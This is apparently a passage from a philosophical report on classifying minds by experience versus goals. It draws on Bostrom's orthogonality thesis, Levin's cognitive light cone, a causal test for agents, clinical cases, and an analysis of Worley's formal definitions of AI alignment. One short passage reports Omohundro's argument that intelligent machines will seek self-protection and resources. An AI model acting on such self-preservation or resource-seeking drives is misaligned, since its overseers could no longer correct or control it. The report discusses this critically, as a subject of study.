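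The map is a warning against assuming that an unfamiliar mind resembles a human one. LessWrong's entry on mind design space points out that we can safely assume many things about a human stranger, such as that he sometimes feels angry and speaks a language. Humans have these traits because of the conditions in which they evolved, so an alien or a machine need not share them.

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky supported the warning by arguing that even if we consider only minds that a trillion bits could specify, any claim about all of them has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. But a claim that is necessarily true has no counterexamples, however many minds are possible, and the count doesn't show which minds anyone is likely to build or meet.

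Yudkowsky also proposed a measure of optimisation that applies to processes with or without minds. Rank the possible outcomes by how well they serve the goal, and let p be the share of them that are at least as good as the actual outcome. The amount of optimisation, in bits, is

log₂(1/p)

Suppose that without a thermostat a room is equally likely to be at any temperature from 0 to 32 degrees, and that the thermostat keeps it within one degree of 20. That range covers 2 of the 32 degrees, so p is 1/16 and the thermostat provides 4 bits of optimisation. But the result depends on how the room would behave without the thermostat. If it were equally likely to be at any temperature from 16 to 24 degrees, p would be 2/8 and the same thermostat would provide only 2 bits.

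Neither the map nor the measure refers to experience. Yudkowsky mainly wanted to predict what artificial minds would do to the world, which depends on what they steer towards and how well.

### Other taxonomies in Yampolskiy's survey

Yampolskiy also surveys schemes that sort minds by ability or design. Ivan Havel gives every conceivable ability its own axis, so each intelligence is a point in a many-dimensional space. Ben Goertzel sorts minds mostly by embodiment, for example by whether they control one body, several, or a changing number. J. Storrs Hall compares developing machines with people and calls a machine "allohuman" if it is as capable as a human but in different areas. In an early scheme, Sloman distinguishes systems by whether they can delay their goals and whether they have motives about their motives.

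Patrick Roberts, unusually, includes feeling among his ten features. In his entry on it, he writes only that we imagine an equally intelligent machine would lack our conscious experience, which doesn't help us decide whether a particular machine has conscious experience.

Yampolskiy accepts consciousness as one basis for classifying minds, but thinks nobody can design a definitive test for it. He adds that consciousness seems to have no important effect on behaviour, and cites thought experiments about intelligent agents without it. These thought experiments are weak evidence about actual animals, because the philosopher who invents such an agent can stipulate that it behaves like a conscious one.

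### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand as its final goal.

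The thesis conflicts with the common assumption that highly intelligent minds would come to share a goal. One argument for the thesis comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so learning more facts would not by itself give a machine new final goals. A critic can reply that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answers that a machine could be very good at finding means to ends without being rational in this fuller sense.

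Bostrom makes an exception for simple minds, since a very unintelligent system may be unable to have a very complex goal. A goal may have to affect a system's decisions to count as the system's own, and a complex goal would then require memory and processing power. A thermostat can aim at 20 degrees but not at a fair compromise between everyone in the house, because it can't represent people or fairness. An engineer could attach a memory chip containing a full description of that goal, but the description wouldn't affect when the heater came on. Intelligence and goals are therefore not completely independent, because only some of the minds that can have goals can have complex ones.

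The thesis does not cover experience. Bostrom was writing about what very capable machines might do, and his 1998 definition of superintelligence left open whether it would be conscious.

If the thesis is true, we can't infer an agent's final goal from its intelligence, but we may be able to predict some of its intermediate goals. Steve Omohundro, whose work Yampolskiy summarises, argues that intelligent machines will want to protect themselves and acquire resources. Both would help with almost any final goal.

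### Levin's cognitive light cone

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* points out that an octopus's intelligence is hard to compare with a dog's because the two animals live and behave so differently. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) proposes comparing the reach of their goals. He uses "goal" as control engineers do, to mean a state that a feedback system acts to bring about or maintain. A mind's cognitive light cone is the region of space and time containing the events it can measure and tries to regulate. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone marks out what it could affect and what could have affected it.

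| | Reach in space | Reach into the past | Reach into the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Its immediate surroundings | Seconds | Seconds |
| Dog | Its local area | Much of its life | Less than two weeks |
| Human | The planet, and sometimes beyond | About a hundred years | Decades or more |

Levin's diagram has a tick in place of the bacterium, but he explains elsewhere how bacteria find food. A bacterium compares the concentration of a nutrient now with that of a moment ago and keeps going in the same direction if it is rising. This requires only a very short memory and lets the bacterium predict only a very short time ahead. A dog remembers far more, but Levin thinks nobody could get one to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks.

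A cone ranks above any smaller cone inside it. The order is only partial, because one animal might act over a wide area but plan only minutes ahead, while another stays in one place but prepares for winter.

A body can contain many selves with cones of different sizes. Levin describes tadpoles whose eyes and jaws experimenters had moved out of place. The organs travelled by unusual paths until they formed a largely normal frog's face, a goal too large for any single cell. He argues that in cancer, a cell loses electrical contact with its neighbours and its cone shrinks until the cell pursues only its own survival and growth.

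The measure leaves some cases unclear. An Arctic tern flies between the polar regions every year. If it represents its destination, its goal spans much of the planet. If it only follows a series of local cues, each of its goals may be much closer. Researchers could not tell which is true from its route alone, but they could move the bird or change the cues and see how it responds. Duration is also ambiguous, because a museum's thermostat may keep a room at 20 degrees for fifty years without anticipating anything.

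Levin leaves experience out of the definition because he wants to compare capacities that outsiders can measure. He returns to it at the end of the paper, under the heading "What Does It Feel Like to be a Pancreas?" He finds it natural to suppose that there is something it is like to be an organ, because at least some nervous systems give rise to experience and, in his view, they differ very little from other networks of cells except in speed. But nobody knows which features of a nervous system produce experience, so it could depend on the differences that do exist. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a later statement of the same framework, treats sentience as fundamentally tied to goal-directed activity. On that view, the goal-based classes would reveal something about experience even though it is not part of the definition of a light cone.

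### A causal test for agents

Under many definitions of agency, a thing can qualify as an agent by luck. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water, but it isn't trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

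Their main example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese by going where it intended or by slipping to the side where the cheese happens to be:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

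A mouse that chooses left has a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the chances for left and right swap. A mouse that switches to the left after learning about the change has adapted to the new consequences of its actions. Kenton and colleagues write that the mouse must be "aware" of the change, but they don't require conscious experience, because learning from repeated trials is enough.

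The same test on a thermostat has two parts:

1. An experimenter replaces the thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat follows its old rule, so when the room is cold it switches on the cooler and makes the room colder. It has not adapted, so it isn't an agent by itself.
2. Suppose the designers had known that the device would be a cooler. They would have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combination is an agent.

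Kenton and colleagues accept both results, and think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They wanted to analyse the incentives of AI systems and find unsafe designs, which required knowing how a system would respond to a change but not whether it felt anything.

The four cases from the start of the report can now be sorted by three of these schemes:

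| | Dennett's creature | Russell and Norvig's agent | Agent on the causal definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Darwinian, by analogy | Simple reflex | Not by itself |
| Chess program | Popperian | Utility-based | Not if its rules are fixed |
| Bat | At least Skinnerian | Uncertain | Yes, if it learns |
| Human | Gregorian | Roughly utility-based | Yes |

The chess program fails the causal test if its programmer built the rules into it. If tournament organisers announced that the checkmated player would win, the program would still try to checkmate its opponent. A bat that stops visiting a feeding ground after finding no food there passes the test, even if it can't plan ahead. The program ranks above such a bat on Dennett's scheme, but only the bat counts as an agent on the causal definition. Goal-based classifications can therefore sort the same two minds differently.

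### Tests, predictions and the choice of description

Goal-based classes are easier to check than experience-based ones, and they can also show people how to influence a system. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* arranges systems by the simplest method that changes what they do. Someone has to alter a clock's mechanism to change what it does, but a thermostat needs only a new set point. A dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. Trying a method can show that a system has been placed too high, as when an argument fails to change what a thermostat does.

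The same approach has guided experiments on living tissue. Levin reports that researchers briefly changed the electrical state of flatworms and produced worms that permanently had two heads, without editing any genes. He interprets this as a change to the body plan that the cells aim at. A critic could call it a chemical switch, and both descriptions might be correct. The goal-based description has some advantage if it led researchers to the experiment, which someone who knew only the chemistry might never have tried.

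If we know which of these groups a system belongs to, we can also infer something about its internal workings without inspecting them. Adlam and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and others that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of its environment.

The main objection is that a system's goals depend partly on who is describing it. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, largely accept this. They hold that a system has a goal whenever goal-based methods work well for predicting and controlling it, and that detecting agency depends on the observer. They count an ordinary thermostat as an agent, which Kenton and colleagues do not. The causal test also depends on some of the describer's choices. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision or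 a goal depends on which other variables the model includes, and that the model's level of detail may affect whether the test detects an agent at all.

Experiments can settle some disagreements about a system's goal. One observer thinks a thermostat aims to keep the room at 20 degrees, and another thinks it aims to keep its own sensor at 20 degrees. If they put a candle beside the sensor, the heater stays off while the room grows cold, which supports the second observer. Now suppose the sensor is a metal strip that bends as it cools, and a third observer thinks the thermostat aims to keep the strip at a certain curve. As long as the curve matches the strip's temperature, the second and third observers will make the same predictions. An experimenter could separate their descriptions by bending the strip by hand, but there will usually be other descriptions that her experiment doesn't separate.

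Dennett answered the objection by arguing that the patterns are real even though someone has to adopt a stance to see them. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a human body from physics alone. If they never thought of people as having beliefs and wants, they would miss that a stockbroker could have placed the same order in countless physically different ways. This is a good reason to think some goal descriptions capture something real, but it doesn't guarantee that a single description is best.

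Most people would expect experience to differ from goals here. A bat's pain doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone finds it useful to describe the bat as being in pain. If they are right, classes based on experience would have more definite members than classes based on goals, though those members would be harder to identify. Dennett would disagree, because he thought there was no fact about the bat's pain beyond what its body and brain are disposed to do.

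## Cases in which experience and goals come apart

To show that classifications of minds by experience and by goals cross-cut, we need one pair of minds that matches in experience but differs in goals, and another that matches in goals but differs in experience. Some candidates are real patients, and others are invented. An invented case may be physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature allow it, or only conceivable, meaning that people can describe it without an obvious contradiction but don't know whether anything like it could exist.

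### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines creatures who stand rooted to the ground and care deeply about the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they hope for sun or rain, but they are constitutionally unable to act and have no disposition even to try. They differ from a paralysed woman, who, as Milligan points out in *Whimsical Desires* (2007), still has dispositions to act, which is part of why her situation is frustrating.

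If Strawson's Weather Watchers are possible, a creature can have a rich inner life without any bodily agency. This doesn't show that a creature can have experience without goals, because a Weather Watcher who longs for sun still wants something. She may even have a goal that her choices serve, such as counting last month's rainy days in her head, since Strawson is concerned only with overt behaviour.

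The most widely held theory of desire implies that Strawson has described something impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), this theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Strawson's creatures have no dispositions to act, so they would have no desires. If they still felt warmth and cold, they would be a better example for our purposes, because they would have experience without goals.

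A defender of the theory might say instead that Weather Watchers do have the disposition, since they would act if they had bodies that could. Strawson replies that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning it into an agent. Otherwise, as Milligan explains, a heap of the chemicals in his body would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone arranged it into him.

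Milligan also gives an everyday example of wanting without acting. A man hopes that his friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet is true. He may hope this very strongly for his friend's sake, though nothing he does could make it true. The example is good evidence that a person can have a particular desire without being disposed to act on it. It is weaker evidence that a creature could have desires without any dispositions to act, since the man has spent his life acting on other desires.

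Strawson thinks desire is essentially connected with pleasure and displeasure, but not with action. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees about action and sees no reason to treat pleasure differently. An office cleaner who says he wants to empty the bin need not expect to enjoy it. Roughley imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who can no longer feel pleasure or displeasure but still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. He thinks they could not want anything if they also lost the ability to have beliefs, because wanting something to be the case requires a conception of things being the case. They resemble Chalmers's Vulcans, whom Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, describes as conscious creatures with no capacity for feelings of this kind. If Disaffected Weather Watchers are possible, two minds can want the same weather even though only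 one of them ever enjoys it.

Both kinds of Weather Watcher are conceivable, unless the action-based theory is right. They may be physically possible too, since no known law requires a brain to have outputs. But evolution is unlikely to produce them, because natural selection favours a brain only for its effects.

### Patients who do not act

Strawson suggested that some people with brain injuries might also have lost their dispositions to act. The nearest actual condition may be akinetic mutism, in which a patient appears awake but does not move or speak. Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues (2014), in *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke*, describe a 48-year-old woman whose eyes moved normally but who did not respond to spoken or visual commands. Such patients are not paralysed. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome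 after Traumatic Brain Injury* attributes the condition to a lack of drive, and notes that muscle tone and reflexes are usually normal.

Some patients recover from akinetic mutism. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* reports two who did so rapidly. A few patients have described what it was like, and Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen published the best-known account in 1983. Their patient said she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply. She had nothing to say, her mind was "empty", and nothing "mattered". She had not been anxious about it.

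If her memory was accurate, she had experiences while wanting little or nothing. That makes her a better example of experience without goals than the Weather Watchers, who care a great deal about the weather. But she was recalling the past after a brain injury, and she may have forgotten wishes she had at the time.

Her case is also weaker if we classify by capacity. Patients with akinetic mutism sometimes swat a fly or answer a telephone, so at least some of them can still act when something prompts them. We also can't assume that other motionless patients feel as she did. *Catatonia Psychopathology and Phenomenology in a Large Dataset* examines accounts of the experiences of 68 people with catatonia, which is a different condition. Thirteen felt unable to move, and one woman was very scared because she thought someone behind her wanted to hurt her.

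### Meditators without aims

Healthy people also report awareness without any sense of striving. In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) asked meditators 92 questions about "pure awareness" and received 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 were usable. In *Effortless awareness*, meditators connected reduced activity in the posterior cingulate cortex with "effortless doing" and "not efforting". *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation* found that meditators varied in how much they controlled their experience. Fourteen deliberately controlled it throughout, others reported complete passivity, and some in between only kept an intention to notice distractions.

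These reports suggest that a person can be aware for a while without feeling that she is pursuing anything. But a goal can guide someone without any feeling of effort, as when a driver follows a familiar road home while thinking about dinner. A meditator who keeps still may be carrying out an intention she formed when she sat down. Even if she briefly has no active aim, she still has her long-term ambitions, as a sleeping chess player does, so she stays in the same goal-based class.

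### Machines that pursue goals

Strawson describes a very simple machine that sorts circular and square pieces through a round hole and a square hole. The circle is slightly wider than the side of the square, say 11 centimetres to the square's 10, so it won't fit through the square hole. The square won't fit through the round hole because it measures about 14 centimetres from corner to corner. The machine sorts the pieces correctly, but it hardly has a goal, since it does nothing to correct a mistake.

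In 1961 Donald Michie built a better example, a set of about 300 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and contained beads whose colours stood for possible moves. A person drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made that move. If the matchboxes won, the person added three beads to each box used, in the colour that had been drawn from it. If they lost, the person removed the beads that had been drawn.

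If a box contains two beads of each of four colours, the chance of drawing green is 2/8, or 25%. A win with green adds three green beads, which raises the chance to 5/11, or about 45%. Over many games the matchboxes play better. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost, they would gradually learn to avoid making three in a row. They therefore pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents, which a chess program with fixed rules fails.

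*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) says that defining agents as things that learn and pursue goals would include very simple programs that play this game. Hardly anyone would think the matchboxes feel anything. On this definition, they are a real example of learning and pursuing a goal without experience.

The objection that a machine's goals belong to the people who design and operate it applies here too. A motor could replace the person who moves the beads, but Michie would still have chosen what counted as winning. But evolution shaped what animals want, and people don't usually conclude from this that a hungry dog has no goals of its own.

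Strawson calls something a "mental being" only if it is capable of experience. By this definition, machines without experience are not minds, so they can't belong to a pair of minds that are sorted differently by experience than by goals. He admits that he is expounding an intuition rather than arguing for it.

The matchbox example is also not evidence about more demanding kinds of agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* distinguishes intentional agents, which act on beliefs, desires and intentions, from reflective agents, which can also endorse these states, and rational agents, which can assess them as well. It leaves open whether any of these kinds of agency requires consciousness. Mogensen (2025) acknowledges in *Once More, Without Feeling* that, on some plausible views, autonomy requires consciousness.

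### Zombies

A philosophical zombie, physically identical to a human but without experience, would meet even these demanding standards, at least in its behaviour. A woman's zombie twin would make the same plans as the woman, examine her own reasons in the same way and change her mind at the same moments. The twin would have what Madva, in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, calls access consciousness, because information would be available to her for deliberating and acting.

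If zombies are possible and having a goal depends only on how a system works, the woman and her zombie twin would have the same goals, but only the woman would have experiences. This would be the clearest case in which the two classifications give different results.

Zombies are conceivable, but Chalmers, who made them famous, thinks the laws of our world rule them out, because here the right physical organisation always comes with experience. Many philosophers think they are impossible in any world. If experience is a process in the brain, a perfect copy of the brain must have it too. Being able to imagine zombies doesn't make them possible, just as someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen even though there couldn't be any.

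Strawson would also deny that a zombie has goals. He holds that desiring something requires consciousness, so the zombie would only behave as if it wanted things.

### Blindsight

People with blindsight use visual information without reporting any sight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues tested one such man, known as T.N., who had lost the main visual area on both sides of his brain after two strokes. He walked down a corridor scattered with boxes and other objects without hitting any of them, and did not realise that he had avoided anything.

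If such reports are correct, visual information can guide a goal-directed action without any visual experience. But T.N. could hear, think and feel his feet on the floor, and he presumably wanted to reach the end of the corridor, so his case doesn't show that a mind can pursue goals without any experience.

The reports may also be misleading. Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight have faint, degraded visual experiences and are reluctant to call them seeing. Suppose a woman says "yes" only when she is certain she saw something. She might have a vague impression of a light, answer "no", and then guess its position correctly because of that impression.

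Strawson imagines a being that is naturally blindsighted. It can sort circles from squares at a distance and has experiences of sound and smell, but not of sight. A sighted being that sorts the same shapes for the same purpose would share its goals but differ in its capacity for experience. This pair avoids the objection that a machine isn't a mind, but nobody has found a naturally blindsighted being.

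### Two hunters after the same moth

It is easier to find examples of two animals that hunt the same food by different senses. A bat and a nighthawk, a bird that catches insects in the air at dusk, may both chase moths around the same street lamp. The bat finds them mainly by echo and the bird by sight. Most bats can also see, so the difference in capacity is that only the bat can perceive by echolocation.

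Both animals are real. If they have experiences, and if echolocation feels different from sight, then animals with the same goal can differ in what they can experience.

A sceptic could question whether the feelings differ. Richard Dawkins suggested that bats might use sensations of colour to represent differences between echoes. In that case, hunting by echo could feel more like seeing than people assume. Two people whose colour experiences were inverted relative to each other would be another pair with the same goals, but nobody has shown that such inversion occurs. Colour-blind people are better evidence because researchers can measure which colours they fail to tell apart. A colour-blind man and his sister may want the same ripe berries even though only she can see the contrast between red and green.

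If the bat or the bird caught a decoy that it couldn't eat, it would presumably drop it. The simplest explanation is that both want food and use different signs to find it. We could describe their goals so finely that they differ, with the bat wanting the source of a certain echo and the bird wanting a certain moving shape, but that wouldn't explain why they would drop the decoy.

### Two fans at the same match

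Suppose two women with equally good eyesight sit side by side at a football match. When a striker shoots, they see nearly the same scene, but one wants the ball to go in and the other wants the goalkeeper to save it. Such pairs exist at matches every week.

Their experiences as a whole are less alike. When the ball goes in, one is delighted and the other is miserable. Their desires may also affect what they notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fan whose desire for her team to win directs her attention to information about the game. In 1954 Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students from Dartmouth and Princeton the same film of a rough match between their teams. The Princeton students counted more than twice as many fouls by Dartmouth as the Dartmouth students did.

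This is a serious objection if we sort minds by what they are experiencing at the moment, but not if we sort them by what they are able to experience. Either fan could feel what the other feels, and would have if the shot had missed. Sorting by capacity therefore puts them in the same class, while sorting by what they want separates them.

The two women show only that experience doesn't determine what someone wants. The example is not evidence about agency, because both form plans, weigh outcomes and learn from mistakes in the same way. Dennett's scheme and Russell and Norvig's would therefore each put both women in the same class.

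### Pain that does not bother the patient

Pain asymbolia seems to separate the sensation of pain from the goal of avoiding it. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that patients say they are in pain, often intense pain, but are not distressed by it and have no wish to avoid its cause. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes a patient reported by Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel in 1928, who could tell sharp from dull all over the body but could not recognise anything unpleasant in a painful stimulus. The same paper counts about 30 reported cases. *Pain asymbolia* credits Schilder with eleven cases between 1928 and 1930, and suggests that the condition may be more common than doctors think.

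If the patients' reports are accurate, knowing that a person feels pain isn't enough to predict what she will avoid. But the patients' experience has changed along with their goals. They no longer find the pain unpleasant, as we would expect from theories that tie valence to motivation. A patient and a healthy woman who burn their hands may therefore share one sensation but differ in their experience as a whole.

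The evidence for pain asymbolia is thin. Schilder and Stengel's patient had sensory aphasia, a disorder that makes language hard to understand, so it isn't certain what the patient meant by "pain". Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients in 1988. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that these patients were in the early phase after a stroke, and that their injuries often extended beyond the insula, the brain region that researchers had blamed for the condition. It reports that no study had replicated the finding after damage to the insula. The patient it describes had lost much of the insula on both sides and could still feel the emotional side of pain. These results are better evidence against the usual explanation, that insula damage causes pain asymbolia, than against the existence of the condition.

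Some patients with pain asymbolia say the pain doesn't seem to be theirs. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* therefore interprets the condition as a loss of the sense that an experience is one's own. If this is right, a patient might ignore a burn because it doesn't seem to be happening to her, and the brain injury has changed her sense of self as well as her response to pain.

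### Which pairs show that the classifications cross-cut

The two fans can have the same experiences but want different things, while the bat and the nighthawk want the same things but have different experiences. These two pairs are enough to show that minds grouped together by the experiences they can have may be separated by what they want, and vice versa. On the usual view, all four can both feel and act, so the result doesn't depend on whether machines are minds or zombies are possible. The result is modest, since few people would expect an animal's senses to determine everything it wants.

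The disputed cases matter more if we ask only whether a mind has any experience and whether it plans. A newborn baby probably feels things but doesn't compare outcomes before acting, so she matches an adult in experience but differs in planning. A pair that matches in planning but differs in experience must include something that plans without experience. A chess program is the obvious candidate, but it qualifies only if it feels nothing, really has goals and counts as a mind. Wilcox (2020) argues in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* that the capacities needed for sentience and for intentional action entail each other, which would mean that nothing can be sentient without being capable of intentional action, or the reverse.

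Cross-cutting is also harder to show if we compare the range of experiences a mind can have with how it chooses its actions. We can easily match agency and vary experience, since a colour-blind chess player and one with typical vision may choose moves in the same way. But we also need two minds with the same range of experience and different kinds of agency. A Weather Watcher and a human weather enthusiast might be such a pair, but Weather Watchers are imaginary. The woman who recovered from akinetic mutism is a real case of altered agency, but her "empty" mind suggests that her experience had changed too.

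| What the two classifications compare | Match in experience, differ in goals or agency | Match in goals or agency, differ in experience | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of experience and what a mind wants | Two football fans | Bat and nighthawk | Hardly |
| Having any experience and planning | Newborn and adult | Chess program and human | The second pair |
| Range of experience and how a mind chooses | Weather Watcher and human | Colour-blind and typical chess players | The first pair |

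The last row has no actual pair of minds as an example, so classifying minds by experience might still draw finer distinctions than classifying them by goals. Every difference in how minds choose could involve some difference in what they can experience.

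## Arguments that goals depend on experience

No known pair of real minds has the same range of experience but different ways of choosing. This may be an accident of which minds exist, or goals and experience may be more deeply connected. Five arguments for a connection support conclusions of different strengths. An argument establishes dependence if it shows that a mind could not have one without the other. It establishes only correlation if it shows that the two usually occur together but could exist separately, like hearts and kidneys. Restricting the word "goal" to conscious beings makes the connection true by definition, which changes how we describe chess programs but not what they can do.

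### Goals and what a mind can represent

A bat can't want to win a chess match, because it can't think about chess. The general argument has two premises:

1. A mind can aim only at outcomes it can represent.
2. It can represent only the contents in T(x), the set of things it can think about.

It follows that a mind's contents limit its goals, but not that they determine them. Suppose one of Strawson's Weather Watchers can think about sun, rain, snow and fog, and no other weather. She can't hope for a hurricane. But she could put any of the four first, any of the other three second, and either of the last two third, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 strict rankings. There are even more if she can rank some kinds of weather equally:

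| Outcomes she can think about | Strict rankings | Rankings with ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 102,247,563 |

A mind that can think about only four things can rank them in 24 ways, without ties. If these rankings are equally likely, someone who knows what the four things are has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the mind's ranking. If the mind learns about a fifth thing, such as hail, the chance falls to 1 in 120. So the more a mind can think about, the harder it is to infer what it wants from what it can think about, which fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Inferring what a mind can think about from what it wants is safer, because a mind that prefers snow to fog must be able to think about both.

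The limit is also looser than it seems. A woman who knows no chemistry can want to take whichever drug will cure her. She is then aiming at a particular molecule that she couldn't describe, by thinking of it as "the drug that will cure me".

The main objection is that observers can attribute goals to a system that represents hardly anything. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures whose brains had at most eight on-off elements (two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements). Blocks fell towards each creature one at a time, and it scored by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. The creatures' brains started without connections and evolved by random mutation and selection. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced creatures with perfect scores.

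An observer can describe such a creature perfectly by saying that it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Yet a creature needed only two hidden elements for a perfect score, and these, together with its motors, could represent at most four bits of information about the world. Larger creatures with ten hidden elements, doing a similar task, represented only about 0.6 bits beyond what their sensors were detecting at the time, which is less information than the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Albantakis chose the goal when she set the selection rule, and she writes that the reason the creatures seem to act with intention lies in us.

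A defender can restrict the argument to goals that a mind represents to itself. The argument then shows that these goals depend on the content of what the mind represents, which is unsurprising, since wanting something in this sense already includes thinking about it. It doesn't show that they depend on feeling. A chess program represents checkmate, and neither premise implies that the program feels anything.

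### Worley's five statements

In 2018 Worley made a more ambitious attempt to describe goals in terms of thoughts. He wanted to formally define alignment, the fit between an AI's values and human values. His definition concerns an AI, A, and humanity, H, and treats humanity as a single agent.

He first considered giving A and H the same utility function. He rejected this because A will probably have preferences about matters that people don't care about, such as details of its own design. Requiring A to give every option at least as much utility as H does fails too, because two agents' utilities have no common scale. He therefore compared only the order in which they rank things, and then revised his definition four times:

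| Statement | What A and H rank | Condition for alignment | Why Worley went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Options, by utility | If H ranks y at least as high as x, so does A | People's preferences are too inconsistent for a utility function |
| 2 | Options, by preference | The same | An option might be a belief, an action or an outcome, which are different types of thing |
| 3 | Noemata, or thoughts | The same | Two agents can't have the same thoughts |
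| 4 | Their own thoughts, with A also modelling H's | If A's model of H ranks y at least as high as x, so does A | A's model might be crude, and H couldn't check it |
| 5 | Their own thoughts, with each modelling the other's | As in Statement 4, and if H's model of A ranks y at least as high as x, so does H | |

In symbols, Statement 1 is that if U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y), then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). This doesn't match Worley's explanation, which allows A to prefer either option when H is indifferent. Suppose H is indifferent between tea and coffee and prefers both to seawater. Under the formula, A must also be indifferent between tea and coffee. A may also be indifferent between tea and seawater, although Worley wanted A to share H's preferences. Replacing both ≤ signs with < would correct both mistakes.

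Worley claims that Statement 1 is a special case of Statement 2, Statement 2 of Statement 3, and Statement 3 of Statement 5. This would make describing an agent by its preferences a special case of describing it by its thoughts. He is right about Statement 1, because every utility function gives a preference ordering. But Statement 2 applies to any set of options, including the moves available to a chess program that has no thoughts. Restricting the options to thoughts gives Statement 3, so Statement 3 is a special case of Statement 2, not the reverse.

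Statement 3 isn't a special case of Statement 5 either. If A and H know each other's thoughts perfectly, Statement 5 requires each to rank y at least as high as x whenever the other does, so their rankings must be identical. Statement 3 requires this only of A. An AI indifferent to all drinks would satisfy Statement 3 but fail Statement 5.

Statement 5 requires too little when the models are inaccurate. Suppose H is a woman who prefers tea to coffee. Her AI wrongly believes that she prefers coffee, so it prefers coffee, while she wrongly believes that it prefers tea. Both conditions hold even though she gets coffee instead of tea.

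### Worley's premises about minds

Statements 3 to 5 apply to an AI only if it has noemata. Worley asserts that any AI worthy of the name, as opposed to a computer program, will be phenomenally conscious. He means that it will experience its own experiences, which he thought everything does to some degree, even rocks. In that sense the premise is true of an AI, but it is also true of an ordinary computer program and does not imply that either one feels anything. He gives no evidence that an AI will be phenomenally conscious in the usual sense.

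Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, treats it as uncertain whether an AI has a mind, and favours assuming that it has none because being wrong would then do less harm. If researchers wrongly assume that an AI has no mind, their methods for changing its code and behaviour will still work. If they wrongly assume that it has one, they may try and fail to engage with its values and its understanding of the world.

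Worley nevertheless recommends assuming that an AI has a mind, because he expects the other methods to fail. An AI that optimises a measure of good behaviour will tend to depart from what people value, and he thinks specifying its values in code would be too complex. These problems are a reason to try methods that engage with a mind, but they aren't evidence that the AI will have one. Such methods may also share the first problem, since researchers would need some measure of whether the AI's values were improving.

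Worley's other premise is that every noema has a purpose and is therefore a value, so thoughts have an order of preference. But someone who thinks about the numbers 17 and 19 may not prefer either. Worley counts this as indifference, and allows that indifference may be the most common preference between two thoughts. If complete indifference counts as an ordering, however, we can order any collection this way, including a heap of pebbles, so the premise doesn't show that thoughts carry values.

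A critic replied in an online discussion that alignment methods don't need to assume a mind. Worley had cited two mathematical papers as examples of the kind of method he wanted, and the critic pointed out that both would also work on mindless programs. For example, someone could build a computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The computer would search for a ten-by-ten pattern that produces exactly 100 gliders, small shapes that move across the grid, and then replace itself with that pattern. It would have an "ontology" in which the world is a grid of cells, and it would "value" 100 gliders.

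A critic held that the papers use words like "values" only as suggestive names for mathematical objects. Worley answered with the example of a program that counts the letter "a" in a file. We can say that its purpose is to count, but the program can't express that purpose to itself. He is probably right that the program doesn't understand what it is doing, but this doesn't answer the critic's objection. Worley conceded that he should perhaps spend more time showing that his approach was feasible.

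Worley's statements make goals depend on experience by definition rather than showing that they do, because from Statement 3 onwards an agent can rank only its thoughts.

### Valence as a command or a motivation

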